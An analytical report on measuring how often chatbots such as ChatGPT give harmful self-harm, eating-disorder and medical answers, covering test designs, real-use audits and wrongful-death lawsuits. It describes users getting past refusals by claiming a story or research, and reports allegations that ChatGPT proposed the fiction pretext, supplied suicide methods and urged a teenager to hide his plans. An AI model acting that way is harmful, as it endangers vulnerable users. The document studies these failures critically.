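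Money from OpenAI would give the institute a reason to be lenient, so it's hard to see how it could explain a report this harsh. The institute's parent organisation, Common Sense Media, has some interest in showing that voluntary safeguards fail, because it sponsored California's Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September and which takes effect in July 2027. The institute says ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements, on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. But OpenAI also endorsed the law, so it and Common Sense Media weren't simply opponents.

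Common Sense Media had also worked with OpenAI on the original parental controls, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*. If an organisation that helped develop them didn't know about the delay a year later, an ordinary parent was unlikely to know.

Common Sense Media's ratings of ChatGPT have become more severe. In August 2025, O'Brien and Ortutay reported that the organisation had labelled the chatbot a "moderate risk" for teenagers. Common Sense Media (2025) raised this to "high risk" in October, after OpenAI introduced parental controls. In November, its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated several chatbots, including ChatGPT, unacceptable for mental health support.

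These ratings don't show that ChatGPT kept getting worse. The 2026 assessment combined two previously separate testing plans and added the red lines for severe harms. The institute warns that the 2025 and 2026 assessments don't directly measure how the product changed.

### Changes since the report

In late October OpenAI announced more protections for teenagers, mostly against violence. Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, which relays a Reuters report, describes new limits on practical information about weapons and an improved system for estimating age. OpenAI will also notify parents if it suspends their child's account over repeated conversations about violence.

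Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* presents these measures as a response to lawsuits and to Common Sense Media's criticism. The better age estimate is relevant to the accounts that stayed in adult mode, although its announcement doesn't show whether those accounts would now switch. The other measures don't change the central dispute, because an alert about a suspended account doesn't help a parent whose child is talking about suicide or food.

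OpenAI repeated its objection to Marketplace in November. At the end of that month, it still warned on its help page that alerts could take up to a few hours, are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. That is a fairer description than parents had in August, but they still can't tell from it how often an alert fails to arrive.

The default settings OpenAI published also changed. In early August, it said the setting that lets it use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models was off by default. By the end of November, it said the same setting was on by default. This change probably doesn't affect alerts, but it shows that recording only "default settings" doesn't give someone else enough information to repeat a test.

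### A retest that would settle it

A retest would need to vary one condition at a time. The institute could begin with 60 accounts and link all of them to parents a week before the test, which would remove any doubt about the delay. A third would have no chat history, a third several weeks of homework questions, and a third several weeks of conversations about distress. Each group would contain equal numbers of free and paid accounts.

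Testers would then make equally serious disclosures on every account, in slightly different words and on different days, so that reviewers wouldn't recognize them as a batch. They would watch the parents' inboxes for a week and record when each alert arrived. They would count alerts from the weeks of preparation separately, because in the original test ChatGPT didn't send a second alert on the same subject.

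Twenty accounts per group should be enough to detect an effect of account history as large as the institute suspects. Suppose parents received alerts from 12 of the 20 accounts with a troubled history and from 2 of the 20 new ones. If the true alert rates were the same, a gap that large would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tests. Similar rates in all three groups would be evidence against the institute's explanation.

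Testing another 20 new accounts an hour after linking would measure the effect of the delay. OpenAI's objection would be right about the alert test if these accounts produced no alerts and the accounts linked for a week produced many, but wrong if new accounts still produced none after a week. The institute should also include some accounts with only harmless conversations, since a system that alerted every parent would otherwise get a perfect score.

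Some people at OpenAI would need to know about the test so that it doesn't take reviewers away from real emergencies, but the reviewers shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers.

OpenAI could resolve the dispute over the original accounts without a new experiment if the institute gave it the account addresses. The company could then look up when each link became active, whether the software flagged the conversation and whether a reviewer saw it.

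## How often does this happen in ordinary use?

A retest of ChatGPT's alerts could measure how often an alert reaches a parent after a teenager discloses a crisis, but not how many teenagers disclose a crisis or what they ask ChatGPT for when they do. Every failure rate from a test has the same limit, because testers rather than ordinary users decide what to ask, how often to ask it and how hard to push.

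Suppose a share $w_k$ of all health conversations are of type $k$, and the chatbot gives a harmful answer in a share $f_k$ of them. Its failure rate among users is then

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

A test can measure each $f_k$, but the $w_k$ have to come from data on real users. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the mix matters.

| Type of conversation | Failure rate | Share of the test | Share of real use |
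|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health question | 0.1% | 10% | 99% |
| Sincere message from someone at risk | 5% | 30% | 0.9% |
| Refusal followed by a pretext or pressure | 50% | 60% | 0.1% |

The same chatbot would have a failure rate of 31.5% in the test and 0.19% among users, about 160 times lower. Everyday questions have by far the lowest failure rate, but there are so many of them that they still produce half of the harmful answers in real use. Stopping every jailbreak would remove only about a quarter of those harmful answers.

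The average also understates the risk to the people most likely to get a harmful answer. If the fifteen-year-old responds to a refusal by saying that her request is for a story, she has a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer in this example. Jailbreak success rates are a fairly good measure of her risk, but they describe the typical user's very badly.

Test designers often deliberately overrepresent dangerous situations. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026, contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, and 28.3% of them are emergencies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Its creators warn that the mix of topics doesn't match how often they come up in ChatGPT. A test that matched real use would consist almost entirely of everyday conversations and reveal very little about emergencies.

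### Prompts written by testers

In an audit published in the medical journal BMJ Open, researchers asked five chatbots 250 questions in all and judged about half of the answers problematic. They wrote the questions to strain the chatbots, ran each one once and used models that are now old. The result is a fair summary of how those models answered hard questions, but it would overstate the rate of problematic answers among users unless users ask equally hard ones. Asking more questions like these would make the figure more precise but no more representative of ordinary use.

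*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) makes the effect of the mix of prompts easier to see. Each of its 11,712 prompts about food combines a description of the user with a request. The user may simply want to eat well, may disclose an eating disorder, or may give a pretext such as a specialist's approval. The request may be ordinary, such as whether butter is all right, or may be for a very restrictive meal plan.

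The team sent the prompts to three small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. One of the paper's authors, a clinician who specialises in eating disorders, then judged 268 of the answers. When the prompt showed no sign of illness and the request was ordinary, the clinician rated the advice unsafe in 4% of cases for Qwen, 30% for Llama and 32% for Gemma. When the request was risky but the prompt still showed no sign of illness, the figure was 71% for all three.

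Pucci and colleagues report that only 44.7% of the 268 answers were safe, although their breakdown by model and type of prompt adds up to at least 52%. Neither average is a good estimate of how often users get safe answers, because the researchers divided the sample about equally among four combinations of user and request. If nine in ten real questions about food are ordinary ones from people who are well, the relevant figures are mostly the lower ones.

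The sample may also not represent the full test. By the team's automatic count, Qwen refused 46% of ordinary requests and 70% of risky ones when the prompt disclosed an eating disorder or contained a pretext. Yet none of Qwen's 45 answers to such prompts in the clinician's sample is a full refusal. Either the sample left out Qwen's refusals or the automatic count wrongly included answers that gave advice.

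The clinician considered whether an answer could plausibly contribute to harm or reinforce disordered behaviour. A meal plan might do so for a girl who is already skipping lunches but have no effect on her brother. So even a perfect record of what chatbots write about food wouldn't be enough to estimate a rate of harm without some information about who was reading.

Tests can also make ordinary use look safer than it is. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than eating disorders, where they missed subtle but critical clues. Testers who write mostly explicit prompts will miss the failures that occur when real people only hint at a problem.

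Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. It found that chatbots now almost never explicitly encourage suicide, but that they still frequently help with creative writing or role-play about the user's own death, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*. That failure is worth fixing, but this simulation also can't show how many people ask for such help.

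### Questions that people already search for

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots under conditions closer to ordinary use. They collected 222 questions asking for medical advice that a search engine suggests because many people search for them, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Between September and December 2024, they typed each question, with nothing added, into the public websites of four chatbots.

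Fifteen physicians graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an answer unsafe if it could harm a patient who acted on it. They marked 5.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers unsafe, compared with 13.1% of Llama's (Meta) and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. Several answers, for example, recommended giving babies water, which can kill a young infant. Nobody used a pretext or argued with a refusal, so these errors did not result from jailbreaking.

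Each chatbot answered only 222 questions, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be roughly 3% to 9% for Claude and 10% to 19% for GPT-4o. Only one physician judged each question, and another might have used a different threshold.

Draelos and colleagues multiply 5% by 43 million medical questions a month to get more than 2 million unsafe answers. In the paper's introduction, however, 43 million is the number of American patients who ask a chatbot a medical question at least once a month. The number of questions must be higher if some patients ask more than one.

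Other choices may push the estimate in the opposite direction. The team left out questions that only seek knowledge, because advice is more likely to cause harm. It split the questions almost equally between internal medicine, children's health and women's health, and gave each question equal weight, although some are far more common than others.

People may also write differently to a chatbot than to a search engine. A parent who types "baby constipated" into a search box might tell ChatGPT that the baby is ten weeks old, which could help the model avoid the mistake. The parent might also add a wrong guess about the cause, and the model might answer as if it were right. The researchers acknowledge that they had no set of real questions from patients to chatbots. Their study is good evidence that unsafe answers to plain questions were easy to find in late 2024, but the 2 million figure is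 a rough guess.

Counting reported cases would probably underestimate how often chatbots give dangerous answers because, according to the paper, nobody may think to check the patient's chat history after a catastrophe.

### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

Stamatis and colleagues examined 10,000 real conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025. All were with Ash, a chatbot made by a company that employs several of the researchers. The users had agreed to share their data for research.

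The audit looked for conversations about suicide or self-harm in which the user received no crisis resource, such as a hotline number. An automated grader checked every conversation four times and flagged 800 in all. The app also has a classifier, separate from the chatbot, that displays a banner with crisis resources, and it had already detected a risk in 456 of these conversations. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot, Ash, had given crisis resources in 77 of those, which left three failures, all about self-harm.

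Those three conversations can produce very different failure rates.

| Compared with | Conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the sample | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Everything the automated grader flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| Confirmed risks that the app's classifier had missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The paper defines its main measure as a share of the confirmed cases, which would be 3.75%, but it reports 0.38%. Neither figure quite measures how often the system fails users in danger, because the psychologists didn't check the 456 conversations the classifier had flagged. If all 456 involved a real risk, the system failed in 3 of 536 risky conversations, or about 0.6%.

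The grader could also have missed cases, so clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing its results. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. The rule of three estimates the upper limit on the true failure rate by dividing 3 by the size of a sample with no failures, which here gives 0.5% of all conversations.

That limit applies to all conversations, and 99% of the sample needed no crisis resource. For people at risk, the evidence is six conversations, all with good responses, which rules out only failure rates above 39%. Those six are also the only check on how many risky conversations the grader misses. It identified all six, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity starts at 54%.

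Ash's results look far better in the audit than on written prompts. When the team sent Ash's model the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts, 6.2% of its answers were harmful, about 400 times the 0.015% in the first row of the table. On the same prompts, the six general-purpose models gave harmful answers between 17% and 52% of the time.

Most of that 400-fold difference arises because the two studies measured different things. All of the Center's prompts were risky, but few of the real conversations were. The prompts went to the model alone, without the classifier or banner that protect Ash's users. The prompt test also counted harmful answers, while the audit counted missing help. If Ash had given someone a hotline number and dangerous advice in the same conversation, the audit would have counted it as a success.

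The researchers also checked the real conversations only for suicide and self-harm, not for the subjects on which Ash did worst. On the Center's prompts without a pretext, Ash's harmful-answer rate was 0.4% for suicide and self-harm, 8.4% for eating disorders and 9.9% for drugs. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the last two rates hold in ordinary use.

Real conversations contained things a tester would be unlikely to invent. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they felt to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources. Two of the three failures look less serious alongside the users' other conversations. One user received a hotline number two sessions later, and the other received resources a week before the failure and again three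 days after it.

None of this gives a rate for ChatGPT or Gemini. People use Ash to talk about their mental health, and its makers trained it for that. Users who agree to share these conversations may also trust the product more, or be in less distress, than those who decline.

### Why OpenAI's percentages don't give a count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

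NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* multiplies the first figure by 900 million weekly users and gets 1.35 million people a week. If the 2025 share still holds for the larger number of users, that is a reasonable estimate of how many people may be telling ChatGPT about suicidal plans, but it doesn't measure how ChatGPT answered them.

According to Digital Trends, OpenAI has also said that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

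The 1% is a share of answers, while the 1.35 million is a number of people, each of whom may get one answer in such a conversation or hundreds. Multiplying them to get 13,500 therefore doesn't give the number of harmful answers a week.

The test conversations also differ from ordinary ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card* describes the company's offline tests as closer to a "worst case", typically using very long conversations that already contain bad answers from past models. Models may do better in real conversations without those earlier bad answers.

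Whether an answer follows OpenAI's policy also doesn't determine whether it is harmful or sufficient. NPR had access to nearly 1,800 pages of Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and gave her the number of the American crisis line. That answer would pass a check for missing hotline numbers, but her mother believes that having the chatbot to talk to kept her from confiding in people who might have saved her.

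The 0.15% figure also leaves out many people who might receive harmful health content, because it doesn't cover eating disorders, drug misuse or bad treatment advice. It may not include people who hide their intention behind a pretext, since the company can only count the signs of risk it recognises.

False alarms could also make the percentage too high. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in every 1,000 and the company didn't correct for that, those users would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15%.

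There is no figure for the share of ChatGPT's answers that are harmful in real conversations of this kind. If 1.35 million people each received ten answers in such conversations every week, the number of harmful answers would depend almost entirely on that share.

| Share of answers that are harmful | Harmful answers a week |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,350 |
| 0.1% | 13,500 |
| 1% | 135,000 |

Ten answers per person is an assumption, but OpenAI can easily count the real number. The harmful share is harder to measure. In the same 2025 announcement, OpenAI reports that responses falling short of its policy on suicide and self-harm became about 65% less frequent as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. To calculate that reduction, it must have had some measure of the rate before and after, which would be close to the harmful share, but it published neither figure.

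### Estimating a failure that hardly ever appears

Reading a random sample is the simplest way to measure the harmful share of conversations, but it works badly for rare failures. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, clinicians would have to read about 300,000 conversations and find no harmful ones. In the Ash study, clinicians could not keep up with even the flagged conversations, so in December the team raised the threshold for review from one flag in the grader's four readings to three.

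A team can save most of that work by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Suppose an automated grader flags 2,000 out of a million conversations. Clinicians read 500 of the flagged ones and find harm in 50, so about 200 of the 2,000 are probably harmful. They also read 3,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and find no harm. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged group, or nearly 1,000 conversations, could still be harmful.

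The total could therefore be from about 200 to 1,200, and most of the uncertainty comes from conversations that the grader marked safe. A company that counted only flagged conversations would report 200, which might be too low by a factor of six. The team can narrow the range by reading more of the conversations that the grader nearly flagged, where missed failures are more likely. In September, Stamatis and colleagues reviewed 318 conversations that the grader had flagged only once or twice and found no failures.

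These methods work only after people have used the chatbot. Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to forecast rare failures from a small test before release. For each prompt, the researchers estimate the chance of a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. For one specific harmful text, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each fragment of the text, without waiting for the model to produce it.

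They then look at the riskiest prompts in the test and how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows. They find that its logarithm follows a power law, a regular curve that they can extend to larger numbers of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Chance of failure on the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 |

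Each time the number of prompts grows a hundredfold, the odds of failure for the prompt most likely to fail lose half their zeros, going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, for example. A tester who tried the first 10,000 prompts once each would probably see no failures and might call the model safe. Extending the trend to a million prompts would suggest that at least one of them is likely to fail about once in every hundred attempts.

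In the paper's experiments, such forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the test contained. The behaviours forecast included help with dangerous chemicals and attempts by a model to gain power. The method could plausibly work for harmful health content too, but somebody would have to test that.

The forecast, like every other test, also requires test prompts that resemble what users will send, and that information is missing. If a new pretext spreads on social media the week after release, the forecast will be too low. Outside testers have a further problem because consumer apps show them the answer but not the probabilities behind it.

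### What independent access to logs would add

Tom Siegel, who heads the institute that tested ChatGPT for Teens, told the Los Angeles Times that the institute hopes OpenAI will share its data and work with outside researchers. The most useful data for measuring how often these failures happen would be a random sample of conversations drawn by the researchers themselves, so that the company couldn't choose which ones they saw.

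WildChat is a public collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a safety test built from it. For each category of harmful content, OpenAI took the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest on its moderation tool. This makes a good stress test but doesn't show how rare such conversations are. A random sample from WildChat would, although only for ChatGPT as it was in 2024 or earlier.

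With current logs, researchers could check OpenAI's detection system against conversations it had classified as harmless. They could also count how often a user is refused, offers a reason and then gets the answer, which would show how common jailbreaks are in ordinary use. And they could search for conversations about eating disorders and drug misuse, for which OpenAI's 2025 announcement gives no figures.

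The researchers could study the chats on the company's systems, with names removed, and publish only counts. This would expose far less than releasing the full chats of someone who has died. Small counts would still need care, because a rare combination of age, place and illness can identify a person.

Even a complete chat log doesn't record what the user does afterwards, so if ChatGPT tells a girl how to hide a skipped lunch, researchers can't tell from the log whether she ate the next day. To find out, they would have to recruit users who agree to share their conversations and answer questions about their health for months afterwards.

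## Does a user's workaround clear the company?

Even if researchers established that the fifteen-year-old skipped lunch because of ChatGPT's advice, OpenAI could reply that the chatbot refused her at first and helped only after she claimed her question was for a story.

The reply is that the company didn't cause the harm, because its terms forbid the use, the safeguard worked at first, and the user then defeated it on purpose. A case before a court in San Francisco tests each of these claims.

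### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that over several months ChatGPT gave him increasingly specific information about suicide methods. It also alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might find, and offered to help him write a suicide note.

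The parents claim that ChatGPT was a defective product, that OpenAI was negligent and that the company failed to warn users of the dangers. They want damages and a court order requiring better safeguards.

OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025, arguing that, if anything could be called the cause, Adam's death resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted by Futurism). According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI also said in the filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

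In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Both sides are therefore arguing from the same conversations, mainly about what they mean.

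### The premises, one at a time

OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PolitiFact. But a company writes a rule like that because it expects some people to break it. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to respond with sympathy when someone mentions suicide, so it plainly expects some users to be suicidal. The terms may help show that Adam broke a rule, but they don't show that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen it.

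The figure of 100 referrals gives some support to the premise that the safeguard worked at first. The family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If every referral followed one of those messages, there was roughly one referral for every four flagged messages. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange. Both sides could be right, because one answer can contain both a crisis number and dangerous information.

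The flags are weaker evidence than their total suggests, because more than half of them, 196, had a confidence score of 50% or less. But 23 scored above 90%, which seems more than enough to justify having a person look at the account.

The family's best reply is to the third premise, that Adam defeated the safeguard on purpose. According to the complaint, ChatGPT itself first raised the idea of fiction. It told Adam that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When it later resisted a question and offered crisis resources, he said he was working on a character, and it answered.

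If that account is accurate, Adam got past a safeguard by using a pretext, but it's hard to call this an ingenious attack when the pretext came from the chatbot. No employee need have intended this. The model may simply have generated a sensible-sounding question about context, from which a suicidal teenager learned which reason would be accepted.

The company also can't blame the pretext for every answer. In the final conversation, as quoted in the complaint, Adam dropped any suggestion of fiction and made his purpose clear, and ChatGPT acknowledged this and kept helping.

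The remaining question is causation. OpenAI says a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT didn't cause the death. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant but don't settle the question, because a death can have several causes. The family needs to prove only that the product was a substantial factor, not the sole cause. A history of suicidal thoughts also makes a person more vulnerable to dangerous advice, so it can support either side.

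J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, called OpenAI's attempt to shift liability disingenuous, according to PolitiFact. He pointed out that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to.

### Luca Walker's research pretext

In a British case, the user apparently thought of his own pretext. *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice*, an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, reports that Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, asked ChatGPT about suicide methods and got past its safeguards by claiming that the questions were for research.

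The entry also states that the chatbot's failure "directly contributed to his death". A language model wrote that text, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that entries don't represent its official views. The summary quotes neither a coroner nor OpenAI, so it isn't evidence of an official finding about the cause of death, and it doesn't give OpenAI's side of the case.

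An inquest in England establishes who died and how, when and where, but the law bars it from deciding civil liability, so a coroner couldn't settle the company's responsibility. A coroner who had the chats could still confirm whether the research claim came before the harmful answers, which is the most important fact here.

If the entry is right about the exchange, OpenAI would have a better argument about intent than it has in Raine, since nothing in the summary suggests that ChatGPT proposed the excuse. But it would be harder for OpenAI to argue that the workaround was unexpected, because anyone can claim to be doing research, and researchers had used similar claims in published tests.

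### What a maker has to foresee

Product-liability law expects makers to guard against foreseeable misuse, meaning uses they don't intend but can reasonably predict. For example, people stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs, so if a chair collapses under someone doing that, its maker can't escape liability just by pointing out that chairs are for sitting on.

The Raine complaint sets out California's two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when somebody uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the second if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. The family argues that ChatGPT fails both.

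Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if the maker proves that it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. "Unforeseeable" therefore matters most of the five kinds of use in OpenAI's answer. Adam's use could be unauthorised, unintended and improper, and still be something a careful company would have planned for.

When misuse falls short of this standard, a jury may still assign part of the blame to the user and reduce the damages accordingly. A workaround could therefore lower the damages a company pays without clearing it of liability.

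The skill a workaround requires is a reasonable guide to whether the company should have expected it. A jury might well find it extraordinary that someone spent a week building an encoded template to extract dangerous health advice. But teenagers often make up excuses when an adult refuses them something, so a company has more reason to expect one to say "it's for a story." Such pretexts work because a chatbot usually can't check them, and OpenAI knew that.

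### Why reproducibility matters in court

A recurring failure is easier to foresee, because a company that tests its product will find it. If a simple pretext reliably turns refusals into harmful answers, the misuse defence has a stronger explanation for what happened to one user, but it is also harder for the company to call the outcome a surprise.

Repeating Adam's conversation with and without the claim about a character would help to separate these possibilities. If the version of GPT-4o that he used gave the same answers equally often without the claim, then the claim made no difference and OpenAI couldn't blame it. If the harmful answers appeared only with the claim, OpenAI would be right that Adam had circumvented a safeguard, but the family could argue that a one-sentence test would have exposed the weakness.

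A very low failure rate would help the company, though less than it might seem, because a failure that looks extraordinary to one family can happen regularly across so many users. Roughly 1.35 million people a week may be telling ChatGPT about suicidal plans. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in a thousand of them offers a pretext and that it works 2% of the time. ChatGPT would then give 27 harmful answers a week, or about 1,400 a year.

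The law also generally requires a maker to foresee only the kind of use and the kind of harm, not the exact conversation. A test that varies the wording, as SAFE-Teen did, is therefore more useful here than one that repeats a single script.

Timing matters too. A failure demonstrated in 2026 doesn't prove what OpenAI could have known in April 2025.

| Evidence of the workaround | What it shows about foreseeability |
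|---|---|
| Company records of earlier users succeeding with the same kind of pretext | The company knew, or could have found out by checking |
| An outside test published before the harm | The weakness was public knowledge |
| A later test of the version the user had | The weakness was easy to find, but not that anyone had found it |
| A test of a newer version | Very little about the version the user had |

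Much of the published research on pretexts came out too late to prove that OpenAI had notice of the problem in Adam's case. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its *Fake Friend* tests in August 2025, four months after he died, and OpenAI released its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning that October. The Center's 2023 study came out before his death, but it used elaborate scripts and concerned eating disorders, not suicide. It shows that OpenAI had reason to test health safeguards against role-play, but not that the company knew about this weakness.

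OpenAI's own records would be much better evidence. The company could hardly call Adam's use unforeseeable if hundreds of users had already got past the safeguards by claiming to write fiction, but its defence would be considerably stronger if he was among the first.

### The case for the company

No safeguard stops every determined user, and product-liability law doesn't require one that does. The family has to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, and a court can weigh a feasible improvement against its drawbacks. If companies were liable for every jailbreak, none could offer a general-purpose chatbot, and some people would lose a source of help they value.

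The family says the improvement was obvious, because OpenAI already had ChatGPT refuse requests for copyrighted text and could have had it end conversations about suicide the same way. I think this comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may feel abandoned if the chatbot cuts them off, whereas being refused song lyrics does almost no harm.

The complaint is also inconsistent about when OpenAI dropped its refusal rule. In one passage, the family alleges that the company replaced outright refusals in May 2024 with an instruction to stay in the conversation. In a later passage, they allege that ChatGPT refused automatically until OpenAI removed the rule in February 2025. OpenAI says it has taken a more sympathetic approach since early 2023. The date matters because the family argues that loosening the rule led to Adam's death. But they accept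 that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT in 2024 not to encourage or enable self-harm, so if ChatGPT gave the alleged answers, it broke the newer rule as well.

The company can also argue that the information was available elsewhere. OpenAI has made a related argument in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that OpenAI told a federal court that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information.

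That argument has some force against a claim that rests only on facts anyone can look up, but the Raine complaint is also about responses tailored to the user, which a library book can't give. It alleges that the chatbot remembered he was 16, commented on his photographs and advised him to keep his plans from his family.

Stricter refusals can also hurt people who need a frank answer for safety, such as a parent whose toddler has been in the medicine cabinet, and people who would stop confiding in anyone if the chatbot turned them away. In October 2025, Altman wrote that restrictions OpenAI had introduced because of mental health concerns had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". The complaint quotes this as evidence of misplaced priorities. Preventing a death does matter far more than enjoyment, so the risk to people who need help is a better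 argument against stricter refusals.

But a company can reject some pretexts without refusing everybody. Under Schoene and Canca's proposal, once a user has disclosed an intention to hurt themselves, a claim of fiction wouldn't easily undo the protection, a rule that would affect few novelists. OpenAI announced changes along these lines in May 2026, which is good evidence that they were feasible by then, but weaker evidence that they were feasible in early 2025.

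Warnings are another way to reduce the danger without refusing more. The family alleges that OpenAI failed to tell users and parents how easily people could get around ChatGPT's safeguards. This claim is harder to rebut by arguing that perfect safeguards are impossible, because a company can disclose a weakness it can't fix. OpenAI publicly acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but it did so on the day the Raines sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A general warning could inform parents without describing a workaround in enough detail to teach it to teenagers.

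### Where the case stands

Raine is now one of the coordinated lawsuits called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over. MLex describes all 12 as wrongful-death suits, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts wrongful-death claims in only five of the eight cases described in the original request.

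On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the company was legally responsible, so their allegations and OpenAI's misuse defence both remain untested.

The court may never need to decide whether Adam's use was foreseeable. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists several questions that come first, including whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and product-liability law generally doesn't cover services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about another company's chatbot, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. That court also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. If OpenAI wins on either question,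 that could end some of the claims even if a jury would have rejected its misuse defence.

### Suits without a workaround

Other plaintiffs say that they, or their children, never tried to get around a chatbot's safeguards. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports on Scott Winters, a former pastor who sued in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that, according to the suit, the chatbot often mixed its advice with spiritual guidance.

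David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him how much to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He says he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

In both cases, the reported allegations are that a man asked for advice and got it, so OpenAI can't say that the men tricked a safeguard. It says instead that ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals, which amounts to calling this an unintended use. But tens of millions of Americans ask chatbots medical questions every month, so a company can easily foresee this use.

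OpenAI may do better on causation in these suits. Winters has to show that he would have sought treatment sooner without the advice, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the worst of his injury. Rosenthal's doctor had apparently given him different advice, and OpenAI can ask why he preferred the chatbot's. His lawyers can reply that he preferred it because it reassured him.

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide, goes further. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into conversations that persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. If the transcripts support this, there was no workaround. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That shows how much the conversations dwelt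 on philosophy, but only the transcripts can show who raised the subject and who kept returning to it.

### What investigators and laws require

In June 2026 several American states sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of an investigation into the safety of its users. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that the company promised to respond "constructively". Investigators can use a subpoena to get a company's existing test results and incident records, but not a failure rate that nobody has measured.

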